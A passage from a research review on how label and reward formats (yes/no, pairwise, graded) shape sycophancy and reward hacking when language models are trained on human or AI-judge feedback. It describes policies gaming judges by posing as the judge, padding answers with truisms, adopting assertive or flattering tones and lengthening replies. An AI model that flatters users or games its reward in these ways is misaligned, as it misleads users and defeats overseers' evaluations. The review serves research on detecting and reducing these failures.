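|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were theirs | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

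In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. Without those pairs, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable. For example, the margin for valid factual claims was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But a reward model could still learn from this preference to reward agreement in general instead of agreement with users who are right.

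### How training amplifies a small preference

A preference of 59% may sound harmless, but training can turn it into a much larger change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why. Suppose training maximizes the reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, \hat{r}(x,y)}$$

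where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $\hat{r}$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues it. Every answer's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its reward.

To see the effect, suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers all score 0.5 points more than corrections. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The trained policy then agrees with probability

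$$\frac{0.2\, e^{0.5\beta}}{0.2\, e^{0.5\beta} + 0.8}$$

which is 40% at $\beta = 2$, 65% at $\beta = 4$ and 93% at $\beta = 8$. If corrections scored 0.5 points more instead, the rate would fall to 3% at $\beta = 4$. The direction depends on which kind of answer the reward favors, and training makes the difference larger.

Shapira and colleagues measured that difference in publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

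This helps explain why results from real training runs are mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy, such as praising an argument because the user liked it, increased as reinforcement learning on Claude 2 progressed. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two forms of sycophancy became less common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 17 language models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

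The amplification formula applies to any reward, whether fitted to comparisons, thumbs or scores. The label format affects amplification only by changing the size or direction of the reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user.

Even a plain "A or B" label can affect that gap by more than you would expect from the number of wins. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine of ten corrections 60% of the time, but beats the tenth, which is excellent, only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons on average, yet the fitted scores put the corrections ahead by an average of about 0.09 points, because the agreeing answer's near-certain loss to the tenth outweighs its narrow advantage over the other nine.

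### Flattery on a seven-point scale

The most direct evidence on numeric ratings comes from two experiments on advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single AI response telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

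Each participant saw only one version and rated its quality from 1 to 7. In both experiments, the sycophantic version scored 9% higher on average, and people's stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. Those who saw it also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

We can roughly convert this effect into a win rate to compare it with the results from binary choices. In the live experiment, sycophancy added 0.46 points to the quality rating (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). The width of that interval suggests that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the effect was about a third of a standard deviation. If one person had rated each version and the two ratings varied independently, the sycophantic version would have been rated higher about 59% of the time.

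That matches how often the more agreeable answer won in unequal pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, though possibly by coincidence. Cheng and colleagues compared strong agreement with strong disagreement, while most pairs in those datasets differed less sharply. Still, the conversion shows that an effect measured on a seven-point scale isn't obviously larger than one measured by choices.

People using a seven-point scale still gave sycophantic answers higher ratings, which also suggests that having only two levels isn't the main cause. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) blames coarse labels. It contends that asking "which response is better?" forces raters to reduce a complicated judgment to a binary choice, which loses much of the judgment but preserves agreement with the user as an easily recognized sign of quality. The argument works better as a criticism of any single overall verdict,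 because a score of 6 out of 7 doesn't separate accuracy from agreeableness either.

### A better answer or a more generous rater

Flattery can raise a rating by making the answer itself seem better, for instance because agreement sounds like insight. It can also put the rater in a good mood, which makes them more generous towards whatever they judge next. A comparison should cancel this generosity, since it applies to both answers, but not the apparent improvement in one answer.

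Suppose two answers would each get 3.0 on a 1–5 scale without flattery. A compliment makes one of them seem 0.3 points better and also makes the rater 0.4 points more generous.

| How people judge the answers | Flattering answer | Plain answer | Advantage of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people each rate one answer | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| One person reads both and compares them | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

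If each impression also contains random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the flattering answer wins 58% of direct comparisons. It would win 69% if the 0.4 points did not cancel. Like any other leniency, the 0.4 points would also cancel in a graded comparison but not in a thumbs-up.

This cancellation depends on the good mood extending to both answers. If the reader instead feels grateful only to the answer that praised them, or finds the plain one cold by contrast, the comparison would still favor flattery. Some evidence suggests that side-by-side reading makes language models harder to persuade. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that a rebuttal swayed models more when it came as a follow-up message than when they evaluated it alongside the original answer.

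Comparing two replies should cancel the effect of flattery best when the flattery came earlier in the conversation, since both replies share everything before them. The advice setting of Williams and colleagues provides an example. Simulated users who followed the policy's harmful suggestion had a good experience and could then rate its later messages higher, so the policy earned more reward by encouraging the harmful action. Comparing two later replies to the same user would have removed this bonus. However, the team built the link between following the suggestion and giving higher ratings into the simulation, and acknowledges that it is unrealistic.

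Flattery can also change people's beliefs, and so bias their later comparisons as well as their later scores. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one. Someone convinced that they did nothing wrong may sincerely find an answer that agrees with them more accurate. If they then compare two new replies, they will tend to choose the one that agrees with them, even if neither contains a compliment.

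The same experiment is weak evidence that general goodwill also plays a part. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot's performance 8% more, on a measure that included whether it was consistent and meticulous, even though agreeing with someone is poor evidence of being meticulous. But they may also have trusted it more because they believed it had judged the conflict correctly. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people read a flattering or a plain answer and then rate an unrelated answer from the same chatbot. Higher ratings from those who read the flattering answer would suggest general goodwill.

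### Users and paid raters

Who provides the labels may matter more than how many levels the ratings have. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers. Someone whose prompt reflects their own mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it, while an independent rater may recognize the mistake.

Williams and colleagues add that a policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can use only tricks that work on raters in general. A user, by contrast, reveals their opinions and weaknesses during the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models respond to such information. Placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while a description of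 someone else made little difference.

The preference datasets offer some support for the conjecture. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the margin in favor of agreement ranged from +23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's users to −2.3 among Community Alignment's annotators. Both groups chose between answers, so the number of rating levels can't explain the gap. But the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, and in the kinds of judgment their organizers asked for. The overall figures fit the conjecture less well, since HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers favored agreement about as much as Chatbot Arena's users did.

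Payment may be the wrong way to divide raters. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers talked to the model themselves, which put them in much the same position as users. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues were more independent, but lacked the knowledge to spot every persuasive error. Even imagining oneself as the user may make agreement attractive. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people judging advice about someone else's conflict from that person's perspective gave sycophantic answers the same 9% advantage as people discussing their own.

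What raters look for also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied only this while training a small Llama model on rewards from a judge model. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, the judge used either a rubric that emphasized the value or one that favored its opposite. Claude Opus generated the rubrics for the values from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric, for example, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under rubrics that emphasized the values and 36.9% under the opposite ones. This gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and 3 points after 1,000. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

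These gaps are modest, and the team deliberately chose values likely to encourage agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that changing the criteria can change how sycophantic a policy becomes, even when the judges stay the same.

No comparable measurement exists for the number of levels. In the worked model of thumbs and five-point ratings, extra levels made flattery about a fifth easier to detect but didn't increase its value relative to quality, though real raters may behave differently. The available evidence therefore gives engineers more reason to change the raters and what they look for than to remove levels from the scale. It doesn't show which has the larger effect, because none of these studies measured both.

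## Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Several teams have had judge models score answers one at a time and also choose between the same answers in pairs. The results conflict, since a confident tone swayed the choices more than the scores, while meaningless added words swayed the scores more. Results from training experiments also conflict.

### Rewriting the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied *distractor features*, properties of an answer that are irrelevant to the stated criterion but sway the judgment. The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. In comparisons, the judge chose A, B or a tie, and the team combined its verdicts from both orders of presentation. In scoring, the judge rated a single answer from 1 to 7, and the team recorded the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the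 probability the judge assigned to each.

The first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from six older chatbots. The team recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic, without correcting errors or changing facts. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of comparisons, but only 9% when the team inferred the preference from two separate scores. The three kinds of rewrite had nearly equal effects, and the large judges were no harder to sway than the small ones.

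Some of the 35% may be reasonable, because the rewriting model was more capable than most of the chatbots and may have made clumsy answers clearer as well as more confident. Judge models also reverse close verdicts for trivial reasons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. A neutral rewrite would have shown how much of the 35% came from the distractor.

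Tripathi and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoided the question of whether a rewrite improved the answer. They wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword. Both answers to each prompt followed all three rules and differed only in a distractor feature. They told the judges to consider only formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

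| Judge model | Equal scores | "Tie" in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The comparing judges rarely used the tie option and tended to favor the answer with the distractor. But the high rate of equal scores may be partly due to the scale stopping at 7. An answer that follows every rule already deserves a 7, so a judge can't score it higher for its confident tone. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judge models' ratings generally bunch near the top, which produces frequent ties.

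The team also tested whether a chatbot could climb a leaderboard by changing its tone. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots with Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score, as in chess, and made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. In the ranking based on comparisons, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose sharply. The ranking based on scores changed less, but it was a poor guide to quality. Its original bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, which put GPT-4 below the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

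### How much of the gap comes from ties

A scale that allows ties can make scores look much more robust than they are. Suppose a confident tone adds half a point to the judge's impression of the losing answer, whether the judge compares answers or scores them separately, and the original gaps between winning and losing answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5 points. In a comparison, the tone flips every pair with a gap below 0.5, which is a third of the pairs. If the judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, the tone flips none, because an answer that loses 5 to 6 has to rise two levels to win and half a point can lift it by at most one, which only produces a tie.

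A policy trained on those scores would still get more reward for a confident tone. Half of the rewritten answers would move up a level and gain a full point, so the average score would rise by half a point, just as it would without rounding. In training, a higher score counts whether or not the answer overtakes another one. The 9% flip rate therefore doesn't measure how much reward a policy could gain by sounding confident.

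The experiment's scores were weighted averages, which should seldom tie exactly, yet 85–93% of the matched pairs tied. The judges probably put nearly all their probability on a single number, or the team rounded the results. Either way, the scores behaved much like whole numbers. Tripathi and colleagues report tie rates only for the matched pairs, so the share of the MT-Bench gap that comes from ties is unknown.

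Ties hide real differences in quality as well as differences in tone. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of the 101 values, and 67% of pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer was better by a reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. A scoring judge may thus miss both an assertive tone and a modest improvement because its scores are too coarse.

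Comparisons have the opposite weakness. The average scores of the two answers in Yagubyan's pairs differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges regularly picked a winner. When Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. Random reversals average out in training, but a policy can exploit a judge that consistently favors the same style when two answers are nearly tied.

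Judges that score one answer at a time don't have to tie often. *J1* (2025) trained judges to score single answers and others to compare two. Its best judge that scored single answers tied on as few as 9% of pairs. Its best judge that compared two answers gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 20% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

Another test by Tripathi and colleagues gives better evidence that ties don't fully explain the difference between the formats. They paired a plain answer that followed all three formatting rules with an assertive one that broke one, two or three of them, and counted how often the two large judges ranked the compliant answer higher. A tie did not count as correct. Without the assertive tone, the judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. With it, comparisons became much less accurate when the assertive answer broke one or two rules, while scores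 stayed about as accurate as before.

Rounding can't produce this pattern, because an answer that scores higher after rounding must also have made a better impression on the judge before rounding. A comparison based on the same impressions would pick the same winner. The comparing judge must have given tone more weight relative to the formatting rules.

### Attractive answers that ignore the instructions

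*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference with almost no ties. The study used a 1–5 scale but ranked answers by their probability-weighted average score, which separates a confident 4 from a hesitant one. One dataset contained 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked polished but didn't follow the instructions. Another contained 358 pairs of more ordinary chatbot answers. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

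| Judge model | Polished but wrong: scores | Polished but wrong: comparison | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Comparisons were more accurate on ordinary answers and less accurate on deceptive ones. The disadvantage on deceptive answers shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so a stronger judge may largely remove it. But these datasets are fixed, and a policy in training would search for the stronger judge's remaining errors.

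One prompt in the deceptive set was a request for an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer listed many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the second described one robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 explained its reasoning about the two answers together, it chose the first, citing its breadth. It chose the second when it assessed each answer separately before choosing, citing the request for a single example.

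Jeong and colleagues turned this into a general method in which the judge first writes an assessment of each answer by itself, then reads both assessments and chooses. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. The final label was still "A or B", so much of the weakness came from how the judge examined the answers rather than from having only two options. They manually checked 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 the judge had correctly described the flaws of the answer it then chose.

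### Meaningless phrases

Comparisons were harder to exploit than scores in an earlier study. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, added short, meaningless phrases to summaries. The average score a small judge model gave the summaries rose from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, while their average probability of winning a comparison rose only from 50% to 51%. These figures have different units, but rankings also showed that scoring was easier to exploit, since the scoring judge ranked nearly every altered text first.

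Raina and colleagues suggest that a judge reading a single text can mistake unfamiliar wording for a sign of quality. In a comparison, a text containing the phrase has to beat a normal text, whichever one it is paired with. That explanation assumes the other text is unaltered, but in a training run both answers may contain the phrase when they come from the same policy.

### Rewarding the winner in training

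In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested comparisons in an actual training run. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the known correct answers to measure reward hacking, but not to train the policy.

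In the main baseline, the judge evaluated each solution eight times, each time deciding whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75. The policy learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell while its reward rose. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks in which it posed as the judge or another participant. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

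The team hoped comparisons would help, since a correct solution might make the error in a wrong one easier to see. They showed the judge two of the policy's solutions and asked it to choose the better one. The winner earned 1 and the loser 0. The policy hacked this reward faster than the single-solution reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that comparisons trained the policy toward the judge's preferences more efficiently but did not help the judge recognize correct solutions, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness.

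A judge forced to choose between two solutions often can't decide by whether the final answer is correct. The policy began with an accuracy of about 65%. If its two solutions to a problem were independent, both would be correct 42% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so at most 46% of pairs would contain one correct and one incorrect answer. The real figure is probably lower because the policy tends to get hard problems wrong on both attempts. In the remaining pairs, the judge has to reward something besides a correct final answer, such as neatness or confidence. An accurate judge of single solutions would give both solutions in such a pair the same reward, and training would not favor either.

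The team describes the comparison experiment as preliminary. It used the full dataset without setting aside problems for validation, and the matching baseline averaged seven votes instead of eight so that both runs used the same number of judgments. The team also didn't examine in detail which tricks the policy learned.

The experiment also changed the reward's resolution. An average of seven yes/no votes can take eight values, while the winner-takes-all reward has only two. The policy hacked the coarser reward faster, which is evidence against the idea that being binary is enough to make a choice safe. But the judge never gave a numeric rating in either run, so the result doesn't show how quickly the policy would have hacked a 1–7 score.

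### Opposite results with images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that relative rewards reduced reward hacking in an image generator. They first trained the generator with GRPO on scores from the reward model UnifiedReward. The scores kept rising while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

The team then kept the same reward model but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it outscored. This substantially reduced the drift. The score on the team's test of how well images match their prompts rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%. A different reward model, which compared two images at a time, raised it to 69.5%, though that model may simply have been better.

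UnifiedReward still judged every image alone in the win-rate version, so side-by-side viewing can't explain the reduced drift. Wang, Li and colleagues blame the drift on GRPO's division by the spread of the scores, which magnifies tiny differences. But win rates also magnify them, because an image that scores only slightly higher counts as a full winner, and GRPO then divides the win rates by their own spread. Win rates probably also help by limiting the influence of extreme scores. In a group of eight, an image far ahead of seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about +2.6 when GRPO uses scores, but only +1.5 when it uses win rates.

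*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the choice of judge mattered more than the format. Policies trained against judge models that did not reason before giving a verdict showed severe reward hacking, whether the judges scored one answer or compared two. Policies trained against reasoning judges did well in both formats according to a stronger judge, but partly because they learned to write answers that fool judge models. The paper describes its work on comparisons as an initial investigation.

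### Possible reconciliations

The table sets out the conditions under which each format did worse.

| Experiment | What could sway the judge | The other answer | More exposed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Assertive, wordy or sycophantic tone | Fixed and unaltered | Comparison |
| Jeong and colleagues | Polish that hides a failure to follow instructions | Fixed and better | Comparison |
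| Raina and colleagues | Meaningless added phrase | Fixed and unaltered | Single score |
| Kenton and colleagues | Anything training finds | From the same policy | Comparison |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Anything training finds | From the same policy | Single score |

The kind of manipulation explains the first three results. Raters recognize a confident tone as a virtue, and it stands out more beside a hesitant answer. A meaningless phrase probably gains nothing from the contrast and may look worse beside normal prose. An engineer worried about style would therefore favor separate scores, and one worried about nonsense would favor comparisons. But a policy can produce both kinds of manipulation during training, and training will reinforce whichever works.

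The two training experiments in which both answers came from the policy disagree, so the source of the other answer doesn't explain why results differ. It may still matter for particular tricks. Early in training, a strange phrase might appear in only one of two answers and lose. If it wins even slightly more often than it loses, it spreads until both answers contain it, and the judge no longer sees a normal one. Using a fixed answer from another model would keep a normal answer in the comparison, but that answer has to be of suitable quality. *QUEST* (2026) compared a policy's research reports with those of a stronger model. The judge preferred the stronger model's report nearly every time, so the policy's rewards collapsed toward zero and gave it almost nothing to learn from. Scoring each report on its own had also failed, because about half received nearly full marks.

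The results seem to depend more on how often the two answers are equally good. Two correct solutions to a math problem are equally good if only the final answer counts, and so are two texts that follow every formatting rule. A judge that must choose between them, or that merely avoids ties, will base the choice on something irrelevant. But two images of the same scene nearly always differ in ways that matter to the viewer, as do most ordinary chatbot answers. Comparisons did worse on tasks where ties are common and better where they are rare. The meaningless phrases are an exception, because comparisons held up even though the altered and unaltered texts were equally good.

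Engineers could test this explanation by letting the judge declare a tie and rewarding both answers equally when it does. The judge would need training or instructions to use the option, since merely offering it produced tie rates of only 2–7% in the matched pairs. Engineers could then rerun Kenton and colleagues' comparison, with two correct solutions earning the same reward, to see whether the policy still hacks this judge faster.

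### Judge models and people

All of these experiments used models as judges or as the source of the reward, and people may respond differently. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by considering only part of the information. This suggests that human raters could also favor the more fluent of two answers. But Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers tended to choose corrections over sycophantic answers, at least on easy misconceptions. A person who knows little about a subject may not doubt a confident answer until they see a second one that contradicts it.

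Tripathi and colleagues' matched answers would work well for a test with people. Researchers could randomly assign raters to give a thumbs up or down, score one answer from 1 to 7, choose between two, or say how much better one is, with ties allowed in both kinds of comparison. They would also need pairs with a real difference in quality, such as one broken formatting rule, to compare its effect with that of tone. This test would isolate the effect of resolution, which none of the experiments in the table does.

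## Yes/no rewards against graded rewards in training

A few training experiments come closer to isolating the effect of resolution. They use the same judge, or nearly the same one, throughout, and give the reward two levels in one run and more in another. The judges are all models, and in most cases their verdicts are used directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. The experiments therefore test the resolution of the reward, which can be much finer than that of the labels in training on human feedback.

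### A yes/no reward for factual accuracy

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, from stating falsehoods. For each of the model's answers, a program picked out relevant passages from web pages, and a larger model, the verifier, checked whether they contradicted the answer. The reward was 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

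Two other runs used graded rewards. In one, the verifier split the answer into factual claims, and the reward was the share of claims that the passages supported. In the other, a judge model rated the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
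| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction, yes/no | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length. The graded claim reward reduced falsehoods in long answers almost as much as the yes/no reward did, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that the policy had learned to write vague, trivially true statements and to add correct facts that nobody asked for. For example, an answer with six supported claims out of ten scores 0.6, and adding ten truisms raises it to 0.8. The yes/no reward stays at 0 while any contradiction remains. With a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, the claim reward lowered the AlpacaEval score less, from 41.7 to 38.4, and the yes/no reward raised it to 43.0.

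These two rewards differ in more than their number of levels. The claim reward requires evidence for every claim, while the yes/no reward requires only that nothing contradict the answer. A correct but obscure detail that the passages don't mention lowers the claim reward but not the yes/no reward. This difference alone would push a policy trained on the claim reward towards generalities that almost any web page confirms.

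### The same verifier with eleven levels

Chen and colleagues also ran a closer test, in which the same verifier compared the whole answer with the passages but gave a rating from 0 to 10. Apart from the part on scoring, its instructions were almost word for word those used for the yes/no verdict. The policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles of writing, which it had not done with the yes/no reward. This is the most direct evidence that extra levels can make a reward easier to exploit.

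The scoring instructions suggest how it happened. A rating of 0–2 meant the verifier was very confident there was an error, 5 that it was unsure, and 8–10 that it was very confident there was none. The extra levels recorded the verifier's confidence, not the number or seriousness of the errors. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are free of errors, but the verifier gives 10 to the two that sound most authoritative and 8 to the rest. Training then reinforces the authoritative tone. Under the yes/no reward, all eight earn 1, so tone has no effect. Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings no longer prevent this problem once a reward model turns them into a continuous score.

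Even this test changed more than the number of rating levels. The yes/no instructions told the verifier to give a 0 only for a clear contradiction, so a doubtful answer earned full reward. On the 0–10 scale, a doubtful answer earned about half. A policy could therefore gain from removing the verifier's uncertainty in the 0–10 run but not in the yes/no run. Converting the 0–10 ratings to yes/no with a cutoff would have separated the effect of the number of levels from the effect of asking about confidence.

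Chen and colleagues applied a cutoff to the claim reward, so an answer scored 1 if the passages supported at least half of its claims and 0 otherwise. This two-level reward was still sensitive to style, and the quality of the policy's answers still fell. Padding still helps under a cutoff. An answer with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding three truisms brings it to seven out of thirteen, and it passes.

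| What the verifier assessed | Two levels | More levels |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | General quality held up | Policy exploited the verifier's taste in style |
| Each claim separately | Reward still sensitive to style | Policy wrote generalities and irrelevant truths |

Of the four combinations, only a yes/no verdict on the whole answer worked. Chen and colleagues attribute their success to both features, and the table supports this. In a further variant, the reward was the share of claims that the passages did not contradict, which removed the penalty for obscure but correct details. The policy then produced true statements that were less relevant to the question.

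### Saying less to avoid mistakes

The policy could also exploit the yes/no reward when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. It earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this. The larger policy in the main run avoided the problem with a penalty of 0.001, so how strong the penalty must be seems to depend on the model.

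A yes/no reward that requires every claim to be true encourages a model to leave claims out. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with five claims has a 77% chance. The expected share of true claims is 95% in both cases, so a graded reward based on that share gives the model no reason to shorten its answer and encourages padding.

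The team wanted some omission, and with an adequate penalty for drifting, the policy mostly left out what it would have got wrong. The yes/no reward also gives a reward of 1 for "I don't know", and the trained policy declined to answer 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of the total to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

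### Rounding a reward model's score

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning a reward model's output into a reward while training a chatbot for emotional support. The model estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply was better than a fixed reference reply. One run used this probability as the reward. The other used a yes/no reward based on whether the model judged the chatbot's reply better.

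The policy eventually hacked the reward in both runs, but it started later with the discrete reward. With this reward model, the policy hacked the reward by writing longer and longer replies, up to the maximum the system allowed. The preferred replies in the model's training data had usually been longer, and the model had learned to treat length as a sign of quality. Rounding would slow the hacking because a little padding that raises the estimate from 60% to 65% increases the graded reward but not the discrete one. But padding that raises the estimate from just below 50% to just above it still earns the full discrete reward.

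Showing the reward model the reference alongside each reply also delayed hacking, from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a judge that reasoned in writing before choosing between the policy's reply and the reference. The judge was less accurate than the reward model on the team's test set (93.3% against 98.0%), but the policy's reward rose steadily and its replies did not suddenly get longer.

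The same project also produced a yes/no reward that failed. To make the chatbot sound more human, a second judge decided whether a person or a machine had written each message. The first version of this judge saw only the message, and the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring whether its replies made sense in the conversation. Showing the judge the conversation worked better, although the reward was still yes/no. Yet the first version had done better in fixed tests. On a set of deliberately difficult messages, it was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the second.

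Two levels may also be fewer than necessary. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that many popular reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good answers. The paper's method runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then uses the results to sort answers into discrete reward levels. In both artificial and more natural tasks, training on these levels led to less reward hacking and better policies than training on the original continuous scores. The paper also proves that some groupings remove much of the oversensitivity while losing little of the model's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. On this view, the problem is having more levels than the judge can reliably distinguish, so a more reliable judge could support more of them.

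### Ties and the speed of learning

A yes/no reward might delay hacking simply because it produces more ties and so teaches everything more slowly. If each of $n$ answers to a prompt passes independently with probability $p$, the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^n + (1-p)^n$$

When the policy passes half the time, all eight answers get the same yes/no reward in less than 1% of groups. These ties make up 43% of groups at a pass rate of 90% or 10%, and 66% at 95% or 5%. A graded reward can still separate the answers in many of the tied groups.

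That can speed up real learning as well as hacking. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, trained small models on science and other reasoning questions with three rewards: a yes/no check of the final answer, a graded comparison with a reference answer, and a rubric covering the results and the reasoning steps. The rubric gave the best average on tests that the judge model did not mark, so the finer reward led to real improvement, though part of the gain may come from the rubric's information about intermediate steps rather than its additional levels.

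Graded and yes/no rewards should be compared at equal real improvement, not after an equal number of steps. Suppose a graded reward adds 2 points of quality and 1 point of flattery every 100 steps, and a yes/no reward adds half as much of each. Both policies gain 2 points of flattery by the time they gain 4 points of quality, which takes 200 steps with the graded reward and 400 with the yes/no reward. If both are compared after 400 steps, the yes/no reward looks safer, with 2 points of flattery against 4, only because its policy has improved half as much.

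A medical experiment shows how the simpler comparison can mislead. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a rubric made a policy's medical advice less appropriate. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model seemed to solve the problem, but the policy had almost stopped learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a procedure that can catch this. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy on unfamiliar prompts, and the gap between their grades indicates how far the policy is exploiting the training judge. The researchers also track the reward on the original task to check that a remedy is not just slowing training down.

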